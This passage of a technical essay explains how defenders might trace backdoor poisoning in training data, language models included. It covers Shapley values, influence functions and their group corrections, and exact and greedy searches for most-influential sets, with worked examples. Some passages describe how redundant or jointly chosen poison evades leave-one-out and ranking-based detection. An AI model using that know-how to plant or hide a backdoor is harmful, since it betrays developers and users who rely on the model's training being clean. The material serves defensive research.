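Ghorbani and Zou tested whether low Shapley values reveal mislabelled training samples. They inspected samples in order from least to most valuable, and on all three models they needed fewer inspections to find the mislabelled ones than with leave-one-out scores. On two of the models, leave-one-out did about as well as inspecting at random. This supports averaging over many subsets, but wrong labels are easier to find than a backdoor because they lower ordinary accuracy, which the experiment used as its score. To find a backdoor, the defender would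 have to use the success rate on triggered inputs as the score, which requires already having some inputs that produce the behaviour.

### The cost of averaging

An exact Shapley value requires the marginal effect of a sample on every possible set of the others, so the work grows as $2^n$. Researchers usually estimate it from a random selection of orders instead. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) gives the number of orders $m$ that is enough to estimate the value of one sample to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$:

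$$m \ge \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

The range $r$ is the difference between the largest and smallest change that the sample can make, about 0.017 in the example. To estimate a share of 0.004 to within 0.002, with a 5 per cent risk of error, a defender needs about 130 orders. Each order requires training a new model after every added sample, so with 100,000 training samples, 130 orders take 13 million training runs.

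This also assumes that the defender can measure the success rate exactly. If each run gives only one yes or no, $r$ is at least 1, and the number of orders rises to about 460,000. For a data set of $N$ samples, estimating all the values from random orders takes about $N^2 \log N$ evaluations, according to *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019). Each evaluation generally requires training a model.

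Ghorbani and Zou save time by stopping each order once the score is close to its value on the full data and counting the remaining changes as zero. This works well for accuracy, which tends to level off early, but it saves little for a backdoor, whose success stays near zero for a long time and levels off late. With a tolerance of 0.01, the procedure would stop only after adding about 218 of the 250 poisoned samples, 87 per cent of the way through a typical order, so it would save about an eighth of the training.

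*Local Shapley* (2026) reduces the number of training runs by evaluating only the subsets that can influence at least one value, each of them once. The reduction depends on how many training samples can affect a given prediction. In a neural network, every sample adjusts the same parameters, so it is hard to tell which samples a defender could safely ignore. The alternative is to use an existing model to estimate the effect of removing samples, without retraining.

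## Estimating the effect of removing a group

Statisticians developed influence functions, which avoid retraining, in the 1970s to study how sensitive a result is to individual data points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning to trace a prediction back to the training points most responsible for it.

### From a sample's weight to the model's output

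Write $\hat\theta$ for the trained parameters, which minimise the average loss over $N$ samples. Now suppose a developer gives one sample $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ and finds the best parameters again:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left\{ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta) \right\}$$

The objective is unchanged at $\varepsilon = 0$, and at $\varepsilon = -1/N$ the extra term cancels the sample's share of the average, which removes the sample. The best parameters follow a path as $\varepsilon$ moves between these values. The influence function gives the direction of that path at $\varepsilon = 0$, and the estimate approximates the rest of the path as a straight line in that direction.

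To find that direction, note that the gradient is zero at a minimum. This holds for every value of $\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

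Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the step of $-1/N$ gives the estimated shift of the parameters:

$$\hat\theta_{D\setminus\{z\}} - \hat\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

Training on $z$ pushes the parameters against the gradient of its loss, so removing $z$ lets them move in the direction of that gradient. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian converts the gradient into an estimate of how far they move. The parameters move little where the loss curves steeply, because the other samples constrain them, but can move far where it is flat.

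The last step is to read off the change in the quantity of interest, $f$, by multiplying the shift by the slope of $f$:

$$\Delta(z) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

A one-parameter model illustrates the estimate. The model always predicts the same number $\theta$, and its loss on a sample with label $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. The training set has eight clean samples with label 0 and two poisoned ones with label 10, so training gives the average label, $\hat\theta = 2$. The gradient of a poisoned sample is $2 - 10 = -8$ and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated shift after removing one is $-8/10 = -0.8$. Retraining on the other nine samples gives a shift of $-0.89$. If $f$ is the loss on the correct answer, 0, its slope at $\hat\theta$ is 2, so the estimated effect is $2 \times (-0.8) = -1.6$, compared with a true leave-one-out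 effect of $-1.38$.

The derivation requires a minimum at which the loss curves upwards in every direction. A linear classifier with a penalty on large weights has one, but a neural network generally doesn't, so researchers usually apply damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. For large models, they also have to approximate the Hessian because it is too big to compute in full. With 8 billion parameters, it would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries.

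### Why the standard group estimate is a sum

Nothing in the derivation changes if the developer gives the extra weight to every sample in a set $S$. The gradient of one sample becomes the sum of the gradients in the set:

$$\Delta(S) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{z \in S} \nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the estimates for the individual samples. A defender can therefore compute one number per training sample and estimate the effect of removing any group by adding the numbers for its members. To find the set of 250 samples with the largest estimated effect, the defender sorts the list and takes the top 250.

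The estimates are additive because they rely on two linear approximations, one for how the parameters respond to the sample weights and one for how $f$ responds to the parameters. Neither response is linear when the model is retrained. Removing the first sample moves the parameters, which changes the gradient of the second sample, the curvature and the slope of $f$. In the one-parameter model, the sum of the estimates for the two poisoned samples predicts that removing both will lower the loss on the correct answer by 3.2, but that loss starts at 2 and can't go below zero.

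### When the ranking survives

Misjudging the size of each group's effect does little harm if the estimates still rank the groups correctly. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they do, using logistic regression on five data sets: hospital readmissions, spam, pictures of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about whether a chemical causes a disease.

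They tried to make the approximation fail. For each data set they built as many as 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training data, and chose most of them so that their members would affect the model in similar ways. Some groups shared a feature value, some were clusters based on features or gradients, and some came from a single class. Others contained samples with strongly positive or strongly negative influence on one test input. They also built random groups for comparison, then retrained the model without each group.

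The predicted effects were often far too small, but their order was nearly right. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree completely, was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison. The estimates usually had the right sign and fell short of the real effect, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on the test input.

This is the best evidence for simply adding up scores. The range of group sizes does not seem to account for much of the correlation, even though larger groups tend to have larger effects by either measure. Koh and colleagues also looked at a data set of sentence pairs written by 380 crowdworkers, with one group per worker. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict their influence, and the correlation with retraining was still 0.77 to 0.86.

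They also proved that none of this is guaranteed. Their analysis compares the influence function with a single Newton step, which recomputes the curvature without the group before inverting it. The Newton step came close to retraining on most of their data, but it needs a new inversion for every group. When the group consists of $c$ copies of one sample, the Newton estimate for a prediction equals the influence estimate multiplied by

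$$\frac{1}{1 - c\,h}$$

where, in linear regression, $h$ is the sample's leverage. For the ten copies with a leverage of 0.09 described earlier, the influence function gives a tenth of the real effect. If every group had the same factor, the ranking would survive. But the factor is large when few remaining samples point in the direction of the removed ones, and close to 1 when many do. Koh and colleagues built a small data set in which it differs so much between groups that a low predicted effect says little about the actual one. In another, with 120 training points in 60 dimensions, they picked pairs of points and a test input for which the influence estimate and the Newton step could even have opposite signs.

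Koh and colleagues chose those cases to make the estimate fail, and they saw nothing so extreme in their real data. But a backdoor is close to such a case by design, because clean data rarely contain its trigger. The estimates could therefore rank a group of ordinary samples with a moderate effect above the poison, even though removing the poison would change the model's response to the trigger far more. Koh and colleagues did not test backdoors, and they left open whether the correlations hold for neural networks.

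### Correcting the parameters

One way to improve the estimate is to replace the first straight line with a curve. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, change the weight of every sample in the group by a fraction $t$, where $t = -1$ means removal, and adjust the other weights so that the total stays the same. The parameters then shift by about $t\,\theta^{(1)} + t^2\theta^{(2)}$. The first coefficient is the usual influence estimate for added weight, divided by $1-p$, where $p$ is the group's share of the data. The second is

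$$\theta^{(2)} = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(I - H^{-1}H_S\right)\theta^{(1)}$$

with $H_S$ for the average Hessian of the samples in the group and $I$ for the identity matrix. The bracket is zero if the group has the same average curvature as the data as a whole. If the group supplies more than its share of the curvature in some direction, removing it leaves the loss flatter there and the parameters move further than the usual estimate.

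The correction can matter even for a very small group, such as 250 poisoned documents among many millions. Although $p$ is tiny in that case, if only the poisoned samples contain the trigger, their average curvature in the trigger's direction is about $1/p$ times that of the whole data set, so $p$ cancels. The correction may still be too small. For the ten copies, if they are a negligible share of the data, it raises the estimate from a tenth of the real effect to 19 per cent of it.

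Basu and colleagues tested their estimate against retraining with groups of 1.6 to 60 per cent of the data. With logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction almost always improved the correlation with the retraining results by more than 40 per cent when they removed over 36 per cent of the samples at random. It helped little for small random groups. For groups drawn from a single class, whose removal changes the parameters more, it improved the correlation by at least 15 per cent at every size.

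In a small neural network with two hidden layers, both the standard and the corrected estimates were too low at all group sizes, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. The correction helped only marginally. So the good rankings that Koh and colleagues found for linear models don't automatically carry over to neural networks, and a more careful expansion of the same kind doesn't restore them.

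### Correcting the target

In May 2026, Heo and colleagues proposed to leave the parameter shift as it is and replace the second straight line, the one for $f$. Write $d_i$ for the estimated shift of the parameters after removing sample $z_i$, and $d_S$ for the sum of these shifts over the group. With $H_f$ for the Hessian of the target, their estimate is

$$\Delta(S) \;\approx\; d_S^{\top}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_S^{\top}H_f\,d_S$$

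The first part is the ordinary sum. The second, which they call the interaction term, splits into contributions from pairs of samples:

$$d_S^{\top}H_f\,d_S = \sum_{i \in S}\kappa(z_i,z_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\kappa(z_i,z_j), \qquad \kappa(a,b) = d_a^{\top}H_f\,d_b$$

The terms that pair a sample with itself correct the estimate for that sample alone, so only the terms that pair two different samples describe an interaction. An interaction here means the difference between the group effect and the sum of the leave-one-out effects.

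If the target curves upwards, $\kappa(a,b)$ is positive when two samples shift the parameters in ways that change the target similarly, and negative when they change it in opposite ways. Near-duplicates give large positive values. Compared with one copy of a sample, ten copies make the ordinary sum ten times as large and the interaction term a hundred times as large. The interaction term shrinks the predicted benefit of removing all the copies if removing each would lower a loss, and increases the predicted harm if removing each would raise it.

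For logistic regression with two classes, Heo and colleagues derive a simple form:

$$\kappa(a,b) = e_a\,e_b\;x_a^{\top}M\,x_b$$

Here $e$ is the model's error on a sample, the predicted probability minus the label, which is 0 or 1. The rest of the product measures how similar the inputs $x_a$ and $x_b$ are, weighted by the matrix $M = H^{-1}H_fH^{-1}/N^2$. If two similar inputs have the same label, their errors have the same sign, so the value is positive and the samples are redundant. If their labels differ, the value is negative, and adding both to the training data helps the model more than their separate effects suggest, because together they show the boundary between the classes. The same pattern appeared in image classifiers, where the lowest average values came from classes that look alike and the highest from pairs within one class.

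### Two poisoned samples

In the one-parameter model, the estimated shift is $-0.8$ for each of the two poisoned samples, or $-1.6$ together, and the loss on the correct answer has a second derivative of 1. The interaction term is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times (-1.6)^2 = 1.28$$

Half of the correction of $1.28$ comes from pairing each sample with itself, and half from pairing the two samples with each other. Adding the correction to the ordinary sum of $-3.2$ gives $-1.92$, close to the true group effect of $-2$.

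A defender could equally well measure the loss on the attacker's answer, 10. Removing the poison raises this loss, and the picture is different:

| Effect of removing both poisoned samples | Loss on the correct answer | Loss on the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without both | −2.00 | +18.00 |
| Two leave-one-out effects by retraining, added up | −2.77 | +15.01 |
| Sum of influence estimates | −3.20 | +12.80 |
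| With the interaction term of Heo and colleagues | −1.92 | +14.08 |
| With the parameter correction of Basu and colleagues | −4.00 | +16.00 |
| With both corrections | −2.00 | +18.00 |

On the attacker's answer, the group effect exceeds the sum of the two leave-one-out effects by 2.99, and the paired part of the interaction term accounts for only 0.64 of this. Most of the difference comes from how far the parameter moves. Removing the first poisoned sample moves it by $-0.89$, and removing the second moves it by a further $-1.11$ because fewer samples are left to hold it in place. Heo and colleagues' formula uses $-0.8$ for each removal.

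The formula omits this mutual support, which also hides redundant poison from leave-one-out tests. The correction by Basu and colleagues gets the full shift of $-2$ right, but then extrapolates linearly and overshoots on the correct answer. Using both is exact in this example only because every loss is a parabola with the same curvature.

### The test against retraining

Heo and colleagues compared their estimate with retraining on six pairs of data set and model. One was logistic regression on handwritten digits, and another was ResNet-9, a small image network, on colour photographs. The other four were networks with two hidden layers, which classified digits or clothing, or predicted concrete strength or the severity of Parkinson's symptoms.

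Each group consisted of a randomly chosen sample and the samples for which the model's outputs were most similar to its output for that one. Groups contained 400 samples, or 100 for the small concrete data set. For each pair, the researchers built 50 such groups, retrained without each group and recorded the change in average test loss. All the groups for a given pair were the same size, so differences in size could not help the estimates rank them.

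The rank correlation of the ordinary sum ranged from strong on the digits to almost zero on the harder pairs. Adding the interaction term gave the highest correlation on all six, with a gain of up to 0.67. The correction of Basu and colleagues was unstable when added to the ordinary sum. When added to the new estimate, it either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially, the opposite of its effect in the one-parameter model. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a neural network's parameters need not change smoothly with the weights, whereas the loss is a smooth function of the parameters.

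The size of the gain may depend partly on the quantity being estimated. Training has already brought the average test loss close to its minimum, where the slope is small and the curvature matters more. For a backdoor, the defender would instead measure the model's response to the trigger, and nobody has shown that the gain is as large for that measure.

### Choosing data for a language model

Retraining a language model without each of many different groups takes too much computation, so Heo and colleagues chose data to add instead. Adding a group instead of removing it reverses the sign of the ordinary sum but not of the interaction term. A greedy search, which picks one example at a time, then favours examples that help the task and penalises those that resemble earlier picks.

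They used the influence score with the interaction term to choose 13,534 examples, 5 per cent of a pool of about 270,000, for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on each of seven tasks. The average result was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random examples and 57.3 for examples chosen by the ordinary influence score, which did worse than random on six of the seven tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, the ordinary score gave 19, compared with 47 for random examples and 53 with the interaction term. The two influence-based methods used the same gradients and differed only in that term, which suggests that redundancy among the top-scoring examples caused the ordinary score's poor results. On five tasks, the new method did best of all those tested. On the mathematics problems, two methods that pick text resembling the task did better, with about 58.

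This shows that good single scores can add up to a bad set in a large model, even when the scores take just as much computation. However, the study used helpful data and did not check whether the estimated group effects were accurate. For poisoned data, *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) found that attack success on Llama-3-8B ranged from 3 to 80 per cent with the same number of poisoned samples, depending only on which set was used. Sets chosen jointly succeeded 30 percentage points more often on average than sets of the samples with the strongest individual influence scores.

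### A threshold far from the trained model

Both corrections still rely on the slope and curvature at the trained model. These are a good basis for estimating small changes, but removing a whole set of poisoned samples is meant to switch the model from one behaviour to another.

The attack success rate can't serve as $f$ directly, because it usually stays the same when the parameters change slightly. Suppose the defender has a smooth version of it, such as the invented success curve with 250 poisoned samples and its midpoint at 150. The estimate from the slope and curvature at 250 is that removing all the poison will lower success by 0.20, but the real drop is 0.999. For removing 100 samples, the estimate is 0.04 and the real drop is 0.50. The curve is almost flat at 250, so its slope and curvature there contain very little information about where the flat part ends.

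Estimating the change in a loss instead changes the error but doesn't remove it. If the attacker's output leads the correct one by 5 in log-odds on a triggered input, and would trail by 5 without the poison, then removing the poison lowers the loss on the correct output from about 5.0 to almost zero. Even when the shift in log-odds is known exactly, the slope of the loss at the trained model predicts a fall of 9.9, and including the curvature reduces this only to 9.6. The correction is small because the curvature at the trained model is about a fortieth of its peak, which occurs where the two outputs are equally likely.

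Using the log-odds would give the right answer here, because they change in a straight line. Consistent with this, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, trained a linear classifier on pictures of clothing and compared first-order rankings of training samples with exact ones. As the change to the parameters grew, the rankings for the loss agreed less with the exact ones, while those for the model's raw output score, before conversion to a probability, stayed accurate. They changed the weight of one sample at a time, so this is evidence about distance, not interactions.

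Using the raw score has drawbacks. Li and colleagues also found that the exact rankings for the score and for the loss differ considerably, so a defender who switches to the score for accuracy may end up with different suspects. In a deep network, the score, like the loss, is not linear in the parameters. To find a distant threshold more dependably, the defender has to remove some samples, retrain and estimate again from the new model, which loses some of the computation that influence functions save.

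## Searching for the most influential set

Estimates of group effects help only if the defender already has a group in mind. A defender who doesn't know which samples are poisoned has to search for one. The usual way to state the problem is to fix a size $k$ and ask which $k$ samples would lower a chosen quantity $f$ the most if the developer removed them and retrained:

$$S_k^{*} = \arg\max_{|S|=k} \left\{ f(\theta_D) - f(\theta_{D\setminus S}) \right\}$$

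Here $\arg\max$ means the set for which the expression is largest. $S_k^{*}$ is the *most influential set* of size $k$. To find the set that raises $f$ the most, the defender swaps the two terms.

The defender rarely knows the right $k$, so Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, look for the smallest set whose removal produces a given change. If that change is the attack failing, this is the set the defender needs to remove to repair the model.

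Trying every set is impractical even for small problems. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 samples out of 100, and Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that checking them at a microsecond each would take roughly 200 days. Checking every set of 11 would take about four and a half years. For 250 documents out of a million, the number of sets has more than a thousand digits, and checking each one requires training a language model.

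### Ranking the samples one by one

Many of the search methods come from economics, where researchers want to know whether a published result depends on a handful of observations. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, proposed the simplest method. It fits the model once, computes an influence score for every sample, and selects the $k$ samples with the highest scores. It then removes those samples and refits the model to measure the actual effect.

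One test of the method used data from a trial of small loans to about 16,500 households in Mexico. The loans appeared to lower business profits by 4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. The predicted effect of removing one household, based on its score, was to raise the estimate by 4.95, enough to change its sign. Refitting without that household gave an estimate of +0.4. Removing 15 households gave +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

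A success is conclusive because the second fit measures the change directly, but a failure is much weaker evidence, since another set of the same size might have worked.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives simple cases where ranking points by influence score fails. In one, 1,000 points scatter around a line with a slope of −1, and a single extra point lies a million units to the right and a million units up. That point alone changes the fitted slope from −1 to almost +1. But its influence score is tiny, because the score is proportional to the point's residual, the gap between its label and the prediction, and the point has pulled the line very close to itself. The ranking picks an ordinary point instead. A poisoned sample that a model has learned well can be missed in a similar way, because its loss gradient is small.

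Replacing the influence scores with exact leave-one-out effects solves this case, but it fails in another. Huang and colleagues put ten points in a clump far to the right of 1,000 ordinary ones. The slope was 0.52 with the clump and −0.99 without it. The top ten points in both rankings were a mixture of clump points and ordinary points, and removing them did not change the slope's sign. Removing a single clump point makes little difference because the other nine keep the line close to where it was.

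The same thing happened with real data on gene activity in mouse brains. Removing the right 172 of 65,539 data points changed the sign of the relationship between two genes. Removing points chosen by the rankings did not change it, even when 1 per cent of the data was removed, almost four times as many points.

### Removing one sample at a time

Greedy search updates the ranking after each removal. It removes the sample with the largest single effect, refits the model, recalculates the effect of every remaining sample and repeats until it has removed $k$ samples. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch outlined the idea in 1980, and Kuschnig and colleagues developed it for influential sets in regression.

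In both of the multi-point cases above, greedy search found a set that changed the sign. Once it has removed one member of the clump, the others have less support and their effects grow. When it used exact single effects, it was the only method that passed every test by Huang and colleagues. On simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 variables, however, it took 76 seconds, while one ranking by influence scores took 0.03 seconds.

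Regression has a shortcut for computing the exact effect of removing a single sample, but neural networks don't. Removing 250 samples one at a time from a set of 100,000, and retraining to test every candidate in each round, would take about 25 million training runs. Using influence scores to choose each sample reduces this to one training run per removal, but the choices are less accurate.

Hu and colleagues analysed when rankings and greedy search fail. One cause is amplification, where a group's effect exceeds the sum of its members' effects, as with the identical copies described earlier. The other is cancellation, where removing a second sample partly reverses the effect of removing the first.

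An invented example shows cancellation. Five points have inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and labels −1, 0, 0, 4 and −3, and the best-fitting line is flat at zero. The defender wants to raise the prediction at input 0 as much as possible by removing two points.

| Points removed | Prediction at input 0 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Rightmost | 1.50 |
| Leftmost | 0.50 |
| Middle | 0 |
| Rightmost and leftmost | 1.33 |
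| Rightmost and middle | 2.14 |

The rightmost and leftmost points have the largest individual effects, so a ranking selects both. Removing both has less effect than removing the rightmost point alone. With all five points present, the leftmost point lies below the line and pulls it down. Without the rightmost point, the line tilts steeply upwards, so its left end drops below the leftmost point, which then pulls it up.

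Greedy search avoids the mistake because it recalculates the effects after the first removal. It then chooses the middle point, whose single effect was zero, and this gives the best possible pair. Hu and colleagues prove for linear regression that, under their assumptions about the labels, greedy search finds the best pair in cases of cancellation if that pair includes the sample with the largest single effect.

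This condition can fail under amplification. Suppose one cluster of similar samples has the largest individual effects, but another has the larger group effect because its members amplify each other's effects more strongly. Greedy search starts with the wrong cluster and never puts a sample back. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist for clusters of identical copies.

Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 per cent of the best possible value on problems with diminishing returns, where each choice adds less the more have already been made. Redundant poisoned samples have the opposite property, since removing one matters more once many others have been removed. If greedy search used the success rate, its first choices would therefore be little better than guesses. A graded measure, such as the log-odds of the attacker's output, could improve these first choices.

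Even so, recalculating the effects helps in practice. Hu and colleagues compared greedy search with ranking on three tasks whose data contained no planted poison: linear regression on concrete strength, logistic regression on waveform data, and a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Greedy search found sets with larger effects on average at every size they tested. For the network, they averaged five training runs to reduce noise and approximated the search because full retraining took too long.

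### An exact formula for one slope

For one important kind of model, Konrad and Kuschnig found a way to get the best set without trying them all. The model predicts a label $y$ as a slope $\beta$ times an input $x$, and $f$ is the fitted slope $\hat\beta$. Let $r_i = y_i - \hat\beta x_i$ be the residual of sample $i$. Removing a set $S$ lowers the slope by exactly

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-S} = \frac{W(S)}{G(S)} = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S} x_i^2}$$

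The formula holds because least squares makes the sum of $x_i r_i$ over all the data equal to zero. If the removed samples contribute $W(S)$, the remaining ones contribute $-W(S)$, and the slope must fall until their sum is zero. Lowering the slope by one unit raises the sum by $G(S)$, the total of $x_i^2$ over the remaining samples, so the slope must fall by $W(S)/G(S)$.

The numerator measures how strongly the removed samples pulled the slope upwards, and the denominator measures how strongly the remaining samples constrain it. Removing a set can therefore have a large effect either because the set pulled strongly on the slope or because the remaining samples constrain it only weakly.

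Both parts are simple sums over samples, but their ratio is not. Write $w_i = x_i r_i$ and $c_i = x_i^2$. Once a developer has removed $S$, also removing sample $i$ lowers the slope by a further

$$\frac{w_i\,G(S) + c_i\,W(S)}{G(S)\,\left(G(S) - c_i\right)}$$

The term $c_i W(S)$ makes the effect of removing sample $i$ depend on which samples have already been removed. If $w_i$ and $W(S)$ are both positive, removing sample $i$ always has a further positive effect, so the cancellation in the previous example cannot happen here. That example needed a line with both an intercept and a slope.

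The invented data below show how the formula works. Suppose an attacker planted B and C to turn a slightly negative slope into a positive one. The fitted slope is 1.5, but A, D and E alone would give −0.17.

| Sample | $x$ | $y$ | $r$ | $w$ | $c$ | Fall in slope if removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B (poisoned) | 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 0.43 |
| C (poisoned) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.29 |
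| D | 1 | −2.5 | −4 | −4 | 1 | −0.40 |
| E | 1 | −4.5 | −6 | −6 | 1 | −0.60 |

The clean sample A has the largest single effect. But removing B and C together lowers the slope by about 1.67, more than twice the sum of their single effects. After B is removed, removing C lowers the slope by 1.24, compared with 0.29 when C is removed alone.

Konrad and Kuschnig define the *joint influence* of a set as its group effect minus the sum of its members' single effects. This is the interaction defined earlier, which is 0.95 for B and C. In this model, the joint influence is positive for any set of two or more samples that all pull the slope upwards, because each removal leaves less data, so the next removal changes the slope more.

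They call a sample *masked* at size $k$ if it belongs to the most influential set of that size but is not among the top $k$ by single effect. C is masked at size two, since it ranks third. Their formula is stricter than this description because it requires at least $k$ samples outside the best set to have larger single effects than the masked sample. No point in their five-point example could meet that requirement, since only two points lie outside the best set of three.

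Greedy search fails on that example because it begins by removing the point with the largest single effect, which is not in the best set, and never puts it back. The same happens in the table above, where greedy search removes A, then B, and leaves a slope of 0.17. Removing B and C instead would have made the slope negative, at −0.17.

### Turning the search into repeated rankings

The obstacle is that the ratio depends on the whole set, so no single ranking of the samples is certain to give the best one. Konrad and Kuschnig remove it with a method that Dinkelbach published in 1967. Suppose the best ratio found so far is $\eta$. A set beats it if $W(S)/G(S) > \eta$. As long as $G(S)$ is positive, this is the same as $W(S) - \eta\,G(S) > 0$. With $T$ for the sum of $c_i$ over all the data, the left side becomes

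$$W(S) - \eta\,G(S) = \sum_{i\in S}(w_i + \eta\,c_i) - \eta\,T$$

The last term is the same for every set, and the rest is a plain sum. The set that makes it largest consists of the $k$ samples with the highest scores $w_i + \eta c_i$, which a computer can find by ranking. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with $\eta = 0$.
2. Give each sample the score $w_i + \eta c_i$ and take the top $k$.
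3. Set $\eta$ to the ratio $W(S)/G(S)$ of that set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set stops changing.

For $k = 2$, the table gives these rounds:

| Round | $\eta$ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Top two | New $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | A, B | 8/6 = 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 6.33 | 8.33 | 7.33 | B, C | 5/3 = 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 9.67 | 8.67 | B, C | 1.67 |

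D and E have negative scores in every round. In the first round, the scores are $w_i$, which gives the same ranking as the influence scores of Broderick and colleagues and leads to the same wrong set. Removing that set lowers the slope by 1.33, so the second round adds 1.33 to each score per unit of $c$. B and C have larger inputs than A, and this addition raises both their scores above A's. The third round returns the same set as the second, which proves that no pair can do better.

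The algorithm can drop A because each round chooses the whole set afresh, whereas greedy search only adds to its earlier choices. Every round before the last finds a set with a higher ratio, and there are finitely many sets, so the search eventually ends.

### Speed and accuracy

Konrad and Kuschnig checked the algorithm against a search of every possible set in small simulated problems, with at most 50 samples and sets of up to three. The algorithm found the best set every time, in more than 10,000 simulations for each kind of data, while greedy search sometimes missed it.

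Across a wide range of larger problems, the algorithm typically needed three rounds and never more than six. It chose 100,000 samples out of a million in less than 200 milliseconds on a single processor thread. A greedy program took as long to choose 50 out of 10,000. The algorithm took fifteen minutes to choose 100 million samples out of a billion.

They also applied it to seven trials of small loans, including the one in Mexico. Greedy search often changed the estimate by nearly as much as the best set but selected different observations. In a trial from Mongolia, it also changed the estimate by less. At one point, the membership of the best set for lowering the estimate changed abruptly, and greedy search could not match it because it could not undo its earlier selections. The gap then widened as more observations were removed.

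This does not contradict Huang and colleagues, who could find no realistic case in which greedy search with exact single effects failed. They counted a search as successful if removing less than 1 per cent of the data changed the sign, whichever observations it chose. This test makes sense for an economist who wants to know whether a result is fragile, but a defender tracing an attack needs the right samples, and a different set with nearly the same effect may be no use.

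### Where the exact method stops

The exact method works for a single regression coefficient and for other quantities that have the same ratio form, such as a prediction that is a fixed multiple of the coefficient. If the regression includes other variables, Konrad and Kuschnig first subtract from $x$ and $y$ what those variables predict. They then hold the adjusted values fixed, so the result is exact for those values but ignores how removing samples would change them.

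The method does not cover deep networks, because no known ratio of two sums describes how retraining changes a network's parameters. The repeated rankings therefore cannot solve the problem exactly. Konrad and Kuschnig's closest example is a regression on the output of a frozen language model. The model turned 5,749 pairs of English sentences into numerical vectors, and a single slope related the similarity of the vectors to the similarity scores in a standard data set. For one pair of news headlines, they had to remove at least 2,545 training pairs, 44 per cent of the data, to push the predicted score above 1, the top of the scale. They searched only for the pairs that affected the slope, not for the data that had trained the language model.

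Search methods for deep networks must therefore use approximations. Even a perfect search might not find the poisoned samples, because the most influential set is defined without regard to where its samples came from.

The most influential single sample in the table is A, which is clean, and the most influential pair is the two poisoned samples. The most influential set of three is A, B and C, whose removal lowers the slope to −3.5, far below the −0.17 that the clean data would give. A defender who did not know that two samples were poisoned could not tell from these effects which set to blame.

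Ordinary data can also contain a small set with a large effect, even without an odd record like A. Broderick and colleagues simulated 5,000 points from a simple linear model that was exactly correct. When the points were noisy enough, the method predicted that removing less than 1 per cent of them would reverse the sign of the slope. They also show that the effect of removing a fixed percentage of the points, chosen to change the result most, does not fade as the data set grows.

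A defender would therefore like to know how large an effect the most influential of so many possible sets would have by chance. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) provides a test for linear least squares that compares the largest effect with what natural sampling variation would produce. With heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are fairly common, even a small set can have a very large effect by chance. An effect above the test's threshold does not prove poisoning, since a typing error or an unusual subgroup could also produce it.

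The German-switching backdoor shows how this could mislead a defender. Suppose a model learned nearly all its German from a few hundred honest documents. Removing those documents would stop the model from switching to German after the trigger, just as removing the poisoned ones would. If the search measured only how often triggered prompts produced German, it could return either set. A defender could tell the two sets apart by also measuring whether the model still answers German questions in German, which it should if only the poisoned documents were removed.

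## Finding a poisoned set in the training data

A defender who can retrain the model can search for poison by splitting the training data in half, training a model on each half, keeping the half that produces the backdoor, and repeating. Programmers use the same method to find the change that broke a program. With one poisoned sample among 10,000, the search takes 14 rounds. It fails when the backdoor needs many poisoned samples at once.

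### Why halving fails

Suppose an attacker poisoned 250 of 10,000 samples, and the backdoor works only if at least 150 of them are present. If the defender splits the data randomly in half, each half contains about 125 poisoned samples. Removing either half and training on the other therefore stops the attack, so the test gives the defender no reason to search one half rather than the other.

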